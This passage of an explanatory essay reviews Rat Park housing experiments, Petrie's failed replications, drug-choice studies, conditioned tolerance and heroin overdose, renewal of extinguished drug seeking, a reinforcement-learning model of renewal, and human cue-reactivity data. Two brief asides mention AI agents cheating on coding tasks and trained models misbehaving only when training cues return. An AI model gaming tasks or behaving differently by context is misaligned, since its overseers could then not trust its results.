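The second experiment, in 1979, used 36 rats that had never had morphine. The researchers let them choose between water and a morphine solution. Rats dislike morphine's bitter taste, so the researchers made the solution more palatable in steps, first by adding sugar and then by reducing the morphine. Housing made little difference while the solution was still bitter, but once it contained 10 percent sugar, the caged rats drank more of it than the colony rats. In the phase when the rats drank the most solution, caged males took 16 times as much morphine for their body weight as colony males, and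 caged females took five times as much as colony females.

These comparisons could not distinguish the effect of housing on a young rat's development from its effect during the test. To separate the two, Alexander, Beyerstein and colleagues (1981), in *Effect of Early and Later Colony Housing on Oral Ingestion of Morphine*, raised 16 rats alone and 16 in Rat Park from the age of three weeks. At 65 days they moved half of each group to the other housing, and at 80 days they began to offer the drinks. They also tested a sweet solution of quinine, a bitter substance, to see whether housing affected the rats' tolerance of bitterness.

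The paper reports individual figures for the males at one concentration, 0.3 milligrams of morphine per millilitre. This table shows the averages calculated from those figures, in milligrams of morphine per kilogram of body weight per day. Each cell averages four rats.

| | Raised alone | Raised in Rat Park |
|---|---|---|
| Caged during the test | 41 | 58 |
| In Rat Park during the test | 15 | 2 |

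Housing during the test made an average difference of about 41 milligrams. This effect was far beyond the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the caged male that drank the least still averaged more than the Rat Park male that drank the most. Early housing made almost no difference on average because its effects nearly cancelled out. Rats raised alone drank more than the others if they now lived in Rat Park, but less if they now lived in cages. This interaction between early and current housing fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

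The same rat could drink very different amounts from day to day. One male that had always lived alone took 77 milligrams per kilogram on the first day, 4 on the second and 82 on the third. Males that had moved from cages to Rat Park also drank more over time, averaging about 4 milligrams per kilogram on the first day at this concentration and about 25 on the fifth. Alexander and colleagues warned that the housing effect might shrink if the rats had longer to drink.

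The effect was in the same direction among females but weaker. Colony females also tended to drink less quinine solution, so distaste for bitterness may explain some of the difference in morphine drinking. After the researchers adjusted for this, housing still had a significant effect on morphine solution as a proportion of all fluid drunk, but not on the amount of morphine consumed.

### How Alexander's group explained the difference

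The early papers drew modest conclusions. The first called sex and housing important variables and warned that theories ignoring them risked being too simple. The 1981 paper concluded that isolation during testing might greatly increase laboratory animals' opiate intake, and that researchers should allow for this when generalising from caged rats.

The researchers favored the explanation that colony rats avoided morphine because it interfered with mating, fighting, nest building and other activities that rats find rewarding in themselves. They thought the evidence was against a more obvious explanation, that morphine relieves the stress of isolation, though they considered it plausible. Isolated rats that were not physically dependent avoided opiates unless the solution was sweet. In other experiments, neither electric shocks nor surgery made caged rats drink more of an opiate.

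Rat Park differed from a cage in both space and company, so the group tested these separately. In a somewhat enlarged cage, the number of rats (one, two or four) made no difference to how much morphine each drank. The researchers then built pens more than 65 times the size of a standard cage. Pairs in pens drank less morphine than single rats in either pens or cages. In a further experiment comparing all four combinations of space and company, rats with both drank the least, while pairs in small cages drank more than single rats. If this result is right, company reduced drinking only when the rats had room to do something together. However, the groups had already differed in the same direction when they drank quinine, before receiving any morphine.

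### Petrie's two replications

The drinking tunnel was a weak point in all three main experiments. In the 1981 study, an electronic fault lost eight of the 31 days of colony data, and the researchers excluded the same days for the caged rats. The lost days included three of the five on quinine and three of the five at 0.5 milligrams of morphine per millilitre, but none at the two weakest concentrations.

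Because the researchers measured each group's drinking with a different method, a systematic error could also look like an effect of housing. If they underestimated leaks from the bottles on the cages, for instance, caged rats would seem to drink more than they did. Gage and Sumnall make this criticism but add that water intake did not show an identical pattern, which is some evidence against such an error. They also point out that the colony's females could become pregnant, that dominant rats might affect the others' drinking, and that making many comparisons among few animals increases the risk of false positives.

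Bruce Petrie, a doctoral student in Alexander's laboratory, tried to repeat the results with better equipment. *Environment Is Not the Most Important Variable in Determining Oral Morphine Consumption* (Petrie, 1996) reports two experiments. Each began with ten male and ten female rats in cages and the same number in a colony. In the first, a computer weighed what each colony rat drank. In the second, Petrie removed the automatic system in case it had caused the first result, and weighed the colony's shared reservoirs instead. The table shows how many grams of each solution a rat drank per day, on average. Every solution contained 10 percent sugar.

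| Solution | First experiment: caged | First experiment: colony | Second experiment: caged | Second experiment: colony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinine | 33.4 | 75.0 | 26.3 | 10.4 |
| Morphine, 1.0 mg/ml | 0.0 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 4.3 |
| Morphine, 0.5 mg/ml | 0.5 | 1.3 | 9.4 | 3.0 |
| Morphine, 0.25 mg/ml | 15.7 | 18.3 | 17.4 | 10.9 |
| Morphine, 0.125 mg/ml | 30.2 | 42.8 | 44.4 | 33.1 |

In the first experiment, colony rats drank significantly more than caged rats at the highest concentration of morphine, the reverse of the original finding. The two groups did not differ significantly at the other three concentrations. In the second experiment, the colony rats again drank more at the highest concentration, but the caged rats drank more at the three lower ones. Petrie could not test these differences for statistical significance because he had only a total for the colony, not figures for individual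 rats.

He counted both experiments as failures to replicate, which is fair for the first, but the second shows a smaller effect in the original direction at most of the concentrations tested. Caged rats drank about 3.1 times as much as colony rats at 0.5 milligrams, 1.6 times as much at 0.25 and 1.3 times as much at 0.125. In the 1981 study, the ratio was about 3.7 at the weakest concentration.

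The quinine results make even this partial support doubtful. In the second experiment, caged rats drank 2.5 times as much quinine solution as colony rats, a larger ratio than for morphine at its two weakest concentrations. In the first experiment, colony rats drank more of both solutions than caged rats did. Housing, or the way Petrie measured drinking, may therefore have affected how much the rats drank of any bittersweet solution, with or without morphine.

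Both experiments also count against Goldstein's view that animals have a natural appetite for opiates. Petrie's rats drank large amounts only when the solution contained little morphine, which suggests to him that they wanted the sugar. But the caged rats in his second experiment took roughly 4 to 6 milligrams of morphine a day at each of the three lower concentrations. Other researchers have interpreted a similar pattern in rats that inject themselves with morphine as evidence that the animals adjust their intake to keep the dose steady.

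### A change in the rats

Petrie's results differed from Alexander's mainly in the caged rats. *Failure to Replicate an Environmental Effect of Morphine Hydrochloride Consumption* (Petrie, 1985), the thesis behind the later article, compares how much the rats drank of the weakest morphine solutions. Caged rats averaged 121.4 grams a day in Alexander's 1981 study and 37.3 across Petrie's two experiments. Colony rats averaged 32.9 grams in the 1981 study and 37.9 in Petrie's experiments.

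Petrie suspected that the rats' genes had changed. Alexander's group had tested the rats for the 1981 paper between April and July 1979. That November, the supplier, Charles River Canada, replaced its breeding colony with animals descended from 500 females and 200 males from Michigan. Other researchers told him that the new rats drank much less alcohol than the old ones, and a published experiment found that the two lines responded differently to a combination of drugs.

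This is a reasonable hypothesis, but Petrie never tested the old and new lines side by side. The supplier had also eliminated several viruses when it changed colonies. Alexander's rats had lived on or above untreated softwood sawdust, which can increase the liver enzymes that break down drugs, whereas Petrie used kiln-dried shavings in the colony and paper under the cages. His rats were about a month older when testing began. The origin of the earlier animals is also in some doubt, because the 1981 paper lists their source as breeding stock at the University of British Columbia, while Petrie says they came from Charles River.

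Even if Petrie was right about the genes, the title of his article goes too far. Housing would have had a large effect on the old line of rats and little or none on the new one. In the additive model's terms, that is an interaction between the kind of rat and its surroundings, so which of the two mattered more would depend on the line of rats.

The 1985 chapter reports that Alexander's laboratory failed to find the housing effect with a tasteless opiate and in two further experiments with morphine, some of which may be Petrie's. The laboratory did reproduce the result of the 1978 experiment in a different strain, Sprague-Dawley rats, but the chapter concludes that the effect was less robust than it had first appeared. In *Addiction*, Alexander (2010) suggested that the failure might be due to the new rats, the new equipment or an effect weaker than he had thought. He remained confident in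 the original experiments, but Rat Park had closed before anyone could settle the matter.

### Injected heroin and cocaine

Drinking is a slow way to get morphine, and the taste complicates the results. Bozarth, Murray and Wise avoided both problems in *Influence of Housing Conditions on the Acquisition of Intravenous Heroin and Cocaine* (1989) by letting rats press a lever to inject themselves with heroin or cocaine. The rats lived either alone or in groups of ten, and each spent two hours a day, five days a week, alone in a chamber with the lever.

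In the heroin experiment, with 22 isolated and 17 grouped rats, the isolated rats took significantly more heroin in the second, third and fourth weeks, but by the fifth week there was no significant difference. The researchers also counted the rats that pressed more often than would be expected of rats receiving only salt water. These made up 63 percent of the isolated rats and 35 percent of the grouped rats in the first week, and 91 and 82 percent in the last. Isolation seems to have had more effect on how fast the rats learned to take heroin than on whether they learned.

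With cocaine, housing had no significant effect at any stage. Half the rats in each group exceeded the salt-water level in the first week. In the last week, 70 percent of the isolated rats and 64 percent of the grouped rats did.

Bozarth and colleagues concluded that rats do not have to be isolated for heroin or cocaine to be rewarding. Their results support that, but the experiment is a poor test of Rat Park. The group cage measured 45 by 101 centimetres, so each of its ten rats had about as much floor space as a rat living alone, and Alexander's follow-up experiments had found that company without extra space made no difference. Each rat also had to be tested alone with the lever, because other rats gnawed through the infusion lines. The researchers doubted that two hours alone was stressful enough to matter, since the sessions took place when rats usually sleep.

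They also suggested that dominant rats in Rat Park might have kept the others away from the morphine. The 1981 data give little support to this for males. Colony males drank as much plain sugar solution from the same tunnel as caged males did, and none drank enough morphine to suggest that he had monopolised it.

Other experiments produced conflicting results for both drugs. Gage and Sumnall describe a 1976 study in which rats from enriched and impoverished surroundings drank similar amounts of morphine, but the enriched rats drank more cocaine. They also describe a 1987 experiment, apparently by Susan Schenk and colleagues, in which isolated rats quickly learned to inject cocaine and rats living in groups did not do so consistently. That result conflicts with the one Bozarth's team published two years later.

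Housing has also affected how much alcohol rats drink. In *Ethanol consumption of rats in individual, group, and colonial housing conditions*, Kulkosky, Zellner and colleagues gave rats plain alcohol and a flavoured, sweeter version. Rats in a naturalistic colony drank less alcohol in total than rats in individual or group cages. When the researchers removed the sweet version, all the groups drank less and the difference disappeared. The 1979 Rat Park experiment similarly found a clear housing effect only when the morphine was sweet enough. If rats barely drink a solution in any housing, an experiment cannot show an effect of housing on how much they drink.

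Khoo (2020) reviews the whole literature in *Have we reproduced Rat Park?* and concludes that nobody has successfully repeated the Rat Park experiments directly, but that the general idea has held up. Social contact and more stimulating housing reliably reduce opioid consumption in rats, and the effect can extend to other drugs. Some studies find no effect, and the results depend on the drug and on the animals' genes, age and sex. The review gives good reason to believe that housing matters, but it does not support the very large ratios from the original experiments.

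### Choosing between a drug and something else

Living conditions can influence drug use by changing the animal, for example by making it more anxious or more sensitive to the drug, or by giving it something else to do when the drug is available. The colony rats in Rat Park drank where they lived, so both influences could have contributed. Bozarth's grouped rats had company between sessions but no alternative to the lever during them. Experiments that offer a choice between a drug and another reward test the second influence directly.

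Alexander's laboratory gave rats a choice between two bittersweet drinks, one containing morphine and the other quinine, which tasted much the same to people. The morphine drink made up about half of what the rats drank in the first eight hours, but they drank very little of it over the next 19 days. Caged females avoided it as much as colony females did, but caged males drank more of it than colony males over the last ten days.

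In a second experiment, caged rats had to choose between morphine and a more bitter quinine solution. At first they hardly drank at all. Then about half settled on the morphine and half on the quinine. When the researchers added naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opiates, to both drinks, the quinine drinkers quickly switched to the morphine. They had apparently put up with the worse taste to avoid morphine's effects. The result is good evidence only about the quinine drinkers, though Peele takes it as unambiguous proof that even caged rats find those effects unpleasant. The other rats had drunk morphine from early on, but perhaps just because it was less bitter.

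Stronger evidence comes from later experiments with injected drugs. In 2007 Magalie Lenoir, Serge Ahmed and colleagues let rats choose either an intravenous dose of cocaine or a short drink of water sweetened with saccharin, but not both. Ninety-four percent of the rats preferred the saccharin. The preference persisted at larger doses of cocaine and in rats with a history of escalating cocaine use.

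In a 2018 study, Marco Venniro, Yavin Shaham and colleagues let rats choose between a drug (methamphetamine or heroin) and a brief period with another rat. The rats overwhelmingly chose the other rat, whether they lived alone or with other rats between sessions, and whether or not they had earlier shown signs of compulsive drug use. But when the researchers delayed access to the other rat, or punished that choice with electric shocks, some of the rats went back to the drug. In this experiment, the value of the alternative at the moment of choice seems to have mattered more than the rats' housing.

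The same animals readily worked for cocaine or heroin when it was the only thing available, so these results do not show that either drug is a weak reward. An experiment with one lever measures whether a rat will take a drug. Adding a second lever for a different reward makes it possible to measure whether the rat will give up that reward to get the drug, which is closer to what people usually mean by addiction. However, a rat that prefers saccharin in a short session may still take a great deal of cocaine at other times.

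For a coding agent, the nearest equivalent of the second lever is an honest solution it can find. The comparison is loose, because an honest program and a successful cheat usually earn the same score, whereas company and heroin are different rewards. Housing has no close equivalent, because a model with fixed parameters does not become lonely or bored between tasks. Only its training and what it encounters during the task can affect what it does.

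### From rats to people

The popular version of Rat Park began while the experiments were still running. In June 1978 the Vancouver Sun reported them under the headline "Contented Rat Rejects Heroin", although the drug was morphine. In the same issue, the head of the province's Alcohol and Drug Commission attacked Alexander's drug policy proposals. According to Gibson, the research then attracted little attention until the early twenty-first century, when campaigners for drug reform took it up.

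Nearly half of the returning soldiers who had been addicted to heroin used it again at home, and fear in combat did not explain which soldiers used it. The colony rats did not give up morphine entirely either. In a widely shared version, which The NewsTalkers' *The Likely Cause of Addiction Has Been Discovered* reprints, the soldiers had moved from "a terrifying cage back to a pleasant one" and no longer wanted heroin. McMillen, who wrote a comic about the rat experiments, explains in *Globalization of Addiction* that he chose not to present them as proof of anything about human drug use, because they are not.

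Gage and Sumnall find no claims about human addiction in the conclusions of the original papers. Alexander developed those claims later. He came to see drug use as an adaptation to conditions in which people cannot live a full social life. In his 2010 essay, he argues that modern societies isolate people by breaking up communities and cultures, and that addiction to drugs, gambling or anything else gives temporary relief or a substitute for what is missing. This view is closer to the stress explanation that his group had doubted in 1981 than to the idea that morphine interferes with a busy life.

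He tried to test the idea in people by having volunteers play prisoners and guards, but learned nothing from it and turned to history. His main example is the Indigenous peoples of western Canada. He argues that addiction was very rare among them until colonial authorities took their land, sent their children to residential schools and banned their ceremonies, and that alcoholism then became widespread. Alcohol became available in the same period, so he adds two comparisons. Where people had alcohol but kept their culture, they drank without widespread alcoholism, and where they lost their culture but had no alcohol, many of the same social problems appeared. If the history is accurate, these comparisons help to separate the effect of alcohol from that of dispossession. But the essay gives no figures for them, and communities that lost their culture usually lost their livelihoods too.

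Experiments on housing show that surroundings can change how much of a drug an animal takes, even when the drug and the effort needed to get it stay the same. They also avoid a problem in most human studies, where people who end up in bad conditions may have differed from others beforehand. But solitary confinement in a small metal cage is an extreme condition for a social animal. We can't infer from a large difference in drug use between caged rats and those in Rat Park how much drug use would fall if a poor neighbourhood got better housing or a lonely person joined a club. Most of the rat experiments also measured only how much of a drug the animals took over a few days or weeks, and few measured anything like dependence.

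People and rats may also differ in how much their early lives matter. In the 1981 experiment, a rat's housing at the time of the test had a much larger effect than where it grew up. Gage and Sumnall point out that in people, the evidence for environmental influences on drug use is particularly strong for the early years. Among the veterans who went back to heroin, those whose parents had several serious problems were much more likely to become addicted again. Moving a rat to a better enclosure at 65 days old is also a far more complete change of circumstances than most adults experience, because people who move still have their families, debts and memories.

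## How places and cues bring drug use back

Extra space or company can change how much of a drug an animal takes even if it has never had the drug before. A cue, however, such as a place or an object, gets its influence from earlier experience with the drug. Someone who has injected heroin in a public toilet for years may want the drug on walking in, while most people would feel no such urge. The cue is part of the situation, but its effect depends on what the person has learned.

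### How a neutral place acquires an effect

Suppose a man always injects heroin in the same room. The drug slows his breathing and dulls pain, and his nervous system responds by counteracting these effects. At first this response begins only once the heroin is acting on him. After many repetitions, it begins as soon as he sees the room and the syringe. This is Pavlovian conditioning, in which a neutral stimulus comes to produce a response because it regularly precedes something that matters to the body.

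If the man then injects, the early response weakens the drug's effect. This is part of tolerance, the declining effect of a repeated dose. If he doesn't, the response has no heroin to counteract, and he may feel something like withdrawal.

Abraham Wikler's *Dynamics of drug dependence* (1973) attributes relapse to two kinds of learning. It argues that people usually start taking a drug for social reasons, but the body's adaptation soon creates a need that each new dose relieves. Places and feelings that have often accompanied withdrawal come to produce it, and the user learns that taking the drug makes it stop. A man who has been free of heroin for months could therefore feel ill on returning to his old neighbourhood and already know that heroin would relieve the illness.

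Keeping an addict in hospital would leave both kinds of learning in place. According to *Wikler's Pharmacologic Theory of Drug Addiction*, treatment based on the theory would have patients go through their usual drug-preparation ritual in a protected setting with no drug available. Repeating the ritual without relief from withdrawal should weaken the response, a process called *extinction*.

Direct evidence that conditioned withdrawal causes relapse is weak. Researchers asked 40 street addicts who had been abstinent outside an institution whether they had ever had conditioned withdrawal symptoms. Eleven had, but the symptoms were infrequent and mild. Only two of them took opiates as a result, and one relapsed. People may fail to recognise a mild conditioned reaction, so the interviews could understate its influence. Cues might also prompt drug use without making anyone feel ill, by drawing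 attention to the drug or reviving the expectation of pleasure.

### Heroin deaths and the place of injection

Experiments on overdose provide the clearest evidence that the body prepares for a drug in a particular place. Siegel, Hinson and colleagues (1982) proposed in *Heroin "Overdose" Death* that some experienced users die because their tolerance fails in surroundings they do not associate with heroin.

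Siegel and colleagues gave rats 15 heroin injections, one every other day, and raised the dose from 1 to 8 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. On the days between, the rats received a sugar solution in a different room. In half of the design, the rats received heroin in their home room and sugar solution in a separate room with constant white noise. The other half reversed the rooms. Every rat then received 15 milligrams of heroin per kilogram in one of the rooms, including a control group that had received only sugar solution until that day.

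| Group | Rats | Died after the large dose |
|---|---|---|
| Tested where they had received heroin | 37 | 32.4% |
| Tested where they had received only sugar solution | 42 | 64.3% |
| No earlier heroin | 28 | 96.4% |

Past heroin use gave some protection in either room. Compared with the control group, the death rate was 32 percentage points lower among rats tested in the "wrong" room and 64 points lower among those tested in the heroin room, so about half of the protection at this dose depended on the place. In all six runs of the experiment, a larger share of rats died in the wrong room than in the heroin room.

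The rats had been injected in that room as often as in the other one, but never with heroin. So although people often describe the room as unfamiliar, the strangeness of a new place cannot explain the difference, which makes the result stronger evidence for conditioning.

Human cases fit the theory but are harder to interpret. *Pavlovian conditioning as a risk factor of heroin 'overdose' death* (Gerevich, Bácskai and colleagues, 2005) describes a man in Budapest who had used heroin for about four years, normally at home with his wife. One day in 1999 they agreed to stop, but he bought heroin anyway, injected it alone in a public toilet to hide it from her, and died. According to *The heroin overdose mystery* (Siegel, 2016), the dose was about the same as the day before, and other people who had bought from the same dealer came to no harm.

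Siegel had earlier interviewed ten overdose survivors, seven of whom had injected in circumstances that were new to them. That proportion is hard to assess without knowing how often the same people injected in new places without harm. People who inject somewhere unusual may also be in a hurry, or alone with nobody to call for help. The rat experiment removed these complications, so it supports the mechanism better than the interviews do.

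### Training in one place, extinction in another

Siegel's rats show that a place can change a drug's effect on the body. Crombag and Shaham (2002), in *Renewal of Drug Seeking by Contextual Cues After Prolonged Extinction in Rats*, tested whether a place can also bring back drug seeking. They used a mixture of heroin and cocaine, known as speedball, and two sets of chambers that differed in appearance, lighting, sound and smell.

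For ten days, rats in context A could press a lever to inject themselves with a drug. Each infusion came with a light and the sound of the pump. On the last day of training, the rats averaged 17.8 infusions and 31.9 presses on the drug lever in two hours, compared with 0.4 presses on a second lever that did nothing. Presses outnumbered infusions because the drug lever had no effect for 20 seconds after each dose.

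Then came 20 days of extinction. Pressing still produced the light and the pump sound, but the researchers had removed the drug. Some rats went through extinction in context A and others in context B. The final test, also without any drug, took place in either context:

| Group | Training | Extinction | Test | Rats | Drug-lever pressing in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal | A | B | A | 13 | Returned to its level before extinction |
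| Control | A | A | A | 6 | Stayed low |
| Control | A | B | B | 6 | Stayed low |
| Novel | A | A | B | 8 | Stayed low |

*Renewal* is the return of an extinguished behaviour when an animal leaves the place where extinction took place. The renewal group pressed the drug lever significantly more than the control and novel groups did, but did not press the inactive lever more. General excitement at being moved is therefore unlikely to explain the result, especially since rats moved to a new chamber after extinction in chamber A did not start pressing again.

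The rats resumed looking for the drug but did not get any. Researchers often call this a model of relapse, although relapse into dependence would involve much more than pressing a lever for two hours.

Renewal alone does not prove that the original learning survived extinction, but Crombag and Shaham thought two other explanations unlikely. The first is that context A itself made the rats want speedball, and extinction in B gave them no chance to unlearn this. If so, moving from A to B should have reduced pressing immediately, but the rats pressed equally often during extinction in either place. The second is that B became a signal to stop, so the rats resumed pressing when they left it. Crombag and Shaham doubted this partly because rats that underwent extinction in A did not resist it more than those that underwent it in B.

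They favoured a third explanation. The light and pump sound had come with speedball during training and with nothing during extinction, so they had two meanings, and the surroundings determined which one the rat retrieved. When the light came on in A, the rat remembered the drug, and in B it remembered the long series of unrewarded presses.

Much other research supports this view. *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse* (Rodríguez-Lausell, Goold and colleagues, 2026) describes extinction as a new memory, tied to a context, that competes with the original association. An extinguished response can also return after a small dose of the drug (*reinstatement*) or just with the passage of time (*spontaneous recovery*). These effects would be hard to explain if extinction had erased the earlier learning.

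Researchers have since found renewal with heroin, cocaine, nicotine and alcohol, each tested separately. *Effects of Vivo Morpholino Knockdown of Lateral Hypothalamus Orexin/Hypocretin on Renewal* also cites demonstrations in human smokers and drinkers. Rats trained to work for sugar show it too, so renewal seems to be a general feature of learning rather than specific to drugs, although alcohol seeking appears to last longer than sugar seeking over repeated tests. Most of the animal experiments used males, and researchers have done little work on prescription opioids or synthetic ones such as fentanyl.

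Returning to the original drinking place (A) has a stronger effect than just leaving the place of extinction. In alcohol experiments, Rodríguez-Lausell and colleagues report more renewal when rats return to A than when they move to a new place after extinction in either A or B. Context matters less once alcohol is available again. Rats resume drinking whether or not they have gone through extinction, although those in the original drinking place start sooner. A reminder of extinction reduces renewal but does not stop this rapid relearning, called *reacquisition*.

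These results help explain why exposure treatment can succeed in a clinic and fail at home. Patients who learn not to respond to a syringe in a hospital room may have learned this mainly for that setting. *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* describes the gains from such treatment as possibly temporary and limited to the place of treatment. A patient who goes back to the streets where he used drugs completes the ABA sequence, with the clinic as B. The Vietnam veterans did not go back to the place where they had been addicted, but the absence of cues cannot fully explain their recovery, since Robins found that most of those who took heroin again did not become addicted again.

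Ordinary extinction largely leaves the old learning intact, but some forms of extinction may alter it. Xue, Luo and colleagues (2012) briefly reminded rats of the drug before each extinction session. Reminders 10 minutes or one hour beforehand reduced the later return of drug seeking, while reminders six hours beforehand did not. This suggests that recalling a memory makes it open to change for a short period. The procedure also reduced craving in abstinent heroin users. *Post-retrieval Extinction Prevents Reconsolidation of Methamphetamine Memory Traces and Subsequent Reinstatement* extends the finding to rats trained with methamphetamine.

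### A learner that files extinction under a new state

Renewal was a problem for a standard theory of how animals learn from rewards. In temporal-difference reinforcement learning, a learner stores a value for each action *a* in each state *s*, its name for the situation it takes itself to be in. The value Q(s, a) is the reward the learner expects. After acting, it calculates a prediction error,

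δ = r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)

where r is the reward received, V(s′) is the value of the state that follows, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. It then adds a fraction α of the error to the old value:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

In an invented example, each trial ends with the lever press, so V(s′) is zero. A dose is worth 10, training has brought the value of pressing to 10, and α is 0.2. On the first press without a drug, the error is −10 and the value drops to 8. It drops to 6.4 on the second press and is about 0.1 after 20. The learned value is then almost gone, so returning the learner to the first chamber should not bring the pressing back.

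*Reconciling reinforcement learning models with behavioral extinction and renewal* (Redish and colleagues, 2007) addressed this by adding a process that identifies the learner's current state. The learner sorts the cues it observes into states and keeps separate values for each. When expected rewards repeatedly fail to arrive, it can infer that the situation has changed and create a new state.

Suppose the split in the example happens after two unrewarded presses. The old state keeps its value of 6.4, and the next 18 presses reduce only the new state's value, from 6.4 to 0.1. The learner stops pressing in the second chamber, but when it meets the cues of the first, it classifies itself as being in the old state, where pressing is still worth 6.4. This kind of learner shows renewal without any special memory for drugs.

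The model would fit the results less well if it gave the two chambers separate states from the start. A rat moved to B would then have no learned reason to press there, but Crombag and Shaham's rats pressed as much in B as in A when extinction began. The model can fit this result if the rat at first treats B as the same situation as A and separates the two only after repeatedly pressing without reward.

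The model can also explain reacquisition, because the drug's return is strong evidence that the old situation is back. It might explain the effect of reminders too, if recalling the drug shortly before extinction keeps the learner in the old state, so that the unrewarded presses lower the old value, but this is speculative. The model also needs a rule for how the learner decides whether a new chamber is more like the place of training or the place of extinction. Different rules would predict different amounts of renewal, which makes the theory flexible but harder to refute.

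Redish and colleagues extended the idea to problem gambling. A gambler who wins early and then loses might blame the losses on different circumstances, such as the wrong machine or the wrong day. The gambler would then still expect to win in the "right" circumstances, no matter how many losses followed.

The effect of cues on drug use has a closer parallel in trained AI agents than the body's response to heroin, which has no counterpart in a language model. Penalising a behaviour in one setting could leave it available in another, and some trained models do misbehave only when cues from their training return. But a language model does not usually store a table of values for named states, so the Redish model describes a possible pattern in these agents, not the mechanism that produces it.

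### Cues, craving and later use in people

Most human research measures how strongly people react to a cue, or how much they crave the drug, and then records their later use, because researchers can't train people to take heroin in one room and test them in another.

A meta-analysis combined 656 results from 237 studies published through 2018, with 51,788 participants in total. A one-unit increase in cue exposure, reaction to cues or craving was associated with about twice the odds of later drug use or relapse (odds ratio 2.05, 95 percent confidence interval 1.94 to 2.15). Doubling the odds would raise a 50 percent chance of use to about 67 percent. The studies used different scales, so a "unit" does not mean the same thing in each.

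The analysis includes 34 studies that compared drug use after drug cues with use after neutral cues, with an odds ratio of 2.28. These studies are its best evidence that cues cause drug use, because researchers controlled what people saw. Craving measured in the presence of a cue had the strongest association with later use, with an odds ratio of 3.01. Most of the evidence concerned nicotine and alcohol, and only nine studies dealt with opioids.

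Publication bias may have inflated the result. A standard correction estimated that 114 results were missing and reduced the overall odds ratio to 1.31, which would raise a 50 percent chance to only 57 percent. That correction works poorly when studies differ as much as these did, so the true average could well lie between the original and corrected odds ratios.

Studies of daily life are less artificial than laboratory studies. In *Real-world alcohol cue exposure and drinking risk in alcohol use disorder*, Ghadami, Sreepada and colleagues (2026) had people in Germany answer questions on their phones several times a day. Seventy-three people aged 17 to 62 with alcohol use disorder took part for six weeks, and 56 risky drinkers aged 19 to 35 took part for four. At each prompt, they reported whether they were drinking and whether they had seen alcohol, or been somewhere with alcohol, since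 the last prompt.

After adjustment for company, mood and recent events, the odds of drinking were 16 times higher in the first group and 29 times higher in the second when people reported a cue than when the same people did not. These ratios greatly overstate the effect of a cue on a sober person, because seeing alcohol counts as a cue and anyone who is already drinking has seen it.

Ghadami and colleagues ran two further analyses to address this problem. One used only prompts that followed a prompt without drinking, and the other used cues from the previous prompt to predict current drinking. The association remained significant in both. Neither analysis completely solves the problem, because in the first the reported cue could still be the drink itself, and in the second a person could have been drinking since the earlier prompt. People also go to bars because they intend to drink. The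 results show that cues and drinking are closely associated in ordinary life, but the size of the causal effect remains uncertain.

### Why reactions to cues predict relapse only modestly

A person's reaction to drug cues in a laboratory does not predict relapse well. The correlation behind the meta-analysis's overall result was about 0.2, at the lower end of Mischel's "personality coefficient". The association was weaker for relapse (odds ratio 1.72), defined as any use by someone who had been abstinent, than for drug use in general (odds ratio 2.56).

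Brain scans do not yet predict treatment outcomes much better. *Cue-Elicited Brain Activity and Treatment Outcomes in Substance Use Disorders* (Evohr, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) combined 51 studies of people in treatment who saw drug cues in a scanner. Drug cues reliably produced more activity than neutral ones in several brain regions. Only 14 of the studies, with 456 participants in total, compared brain activity before treatment with later outcomes. Patients with less activity in the insula, a region involved in awareness of the body, tended to do better. But the samples ranged from 17 to 87 people, and statistical tests suggested selective reporting for some of the regions that predicted outcomes.

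The link between cue reactions and drug use also depends on how far ahead researchers try to predict. *Does Attentional Bias Predict Relapse in Addiction?* reviews studies that followed people over time. One, by Marhe, Waters and colleagues, measured how much heroin and cocaine words distracted 64 people in daily life. Distraction was related to relapse within about the first week, but not to later relapse. Only ten people relapsed in that early period. The large meta-analysis also found stronger associations on the same day than over longer periods. A reaction to a cue may therefore reflect a passing state as much as a lasting sensitivity.

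Factors other than cues also influence relapse. *Psychological factors predicting patients' risk of relapse after enrollment*, a review of 45 studies, found only an indication that craving predicts relapse for some drugs. It found that how much people were using at the start of treatment was an important predictor for opioids.

Cues may strongly affect drug use even though patients' reactions to them predict it only weakly. As with the cheating tests, an influence that raised everybody's risk equally would not show up in a correlation. Patients also meet different cues after treatment. A man who reacts strongly to a photograph of a syringe may never see a real one again, while a man who reacts less may go home to a flat where friends inject every evening.

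People seem to differ in which situations affect them. Ghadami and colleagues estimated how closely each participant's drinking followed alcohol cues, being in company, and contact with usual drinking companions. They then sorted the participants into two groups by whether their drinking was more closely related to cues or to social context. *Ecological momentary assessments and interventions for youth substance use across clinical settings*, a review of similar studies of young people, also found large differences in what preceded drug use. Among those in treatment, craving was consistently linked to earlier use and social experiences in young adults, while the findings for adolescents pointed more to their surroundings and company.

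Such differences resemble the "if ... then" patterns that Mischel and Shoda found among children at camp. A cue that tempts one drinker may hardly affect another. The two groups of drinkers are only a tentative example, because the sorting method divides people into groups even when they vary continuously. Ghadami and colleagues call the groups candidates for future validation. A convincing test would be to measure the same people again months later and check whether those who had responded mainly to cues still did.

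## Who becomes dependent after exposure

Cues trigger relapse only in people who have learned to associate them with a drug, and most people who try a drug never become dependent on it. A person may move from no use to use, then to dependence, remission and relapse, and each of these transitions may have different causes. For example, a cheap supply could explain why a student first takes cocaine, but not why she still takes it at 40 when her friends stopped at 25.

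Warner, Kessler and Hughes (1995), in *Prevalence and correlates of drug use and dependence in the United States*, found that one set of demographic characteristics predicted who had ever used drugs, another predicted which users became dependent, and a third predicted who was still dependent. A study that compares dependent people with everyone else combines these stages, so it may mostly identify what leads people to try drugs.

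### How many users become dependent

Anthony, Warner and Kessler (1994), in *Comparative Epidemiology of Dependence on Tobacco, Alcohol, Controlled Substances, and Inhalants*, used interviews from 1990 to 1992 with 8,098 Americans aged 15 to 54. They counted a person as having been dependent if at least three of nine signs, such as withdrawal symptoms or failed attempts to stop, had ever lasted a month or recurred over a longer time. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011), in *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence*, used a later, larger survey to estimate the chance of dependence within ten years of first use and over a lifetime. The last two columns of this table give their estimates, as quoted by the reference site Drug Policy Facts.

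| Drug | Ever used it (1990–92) | Users dependent by the interview (1990–92) | Users dependent within ten years (2011) | Users dependent in their lifetime (2011) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco or nicotine | 75.6% | 31.9% | 15.6% | 67.5% |
| Heroin | 1.5% | 23.1% | – | – |
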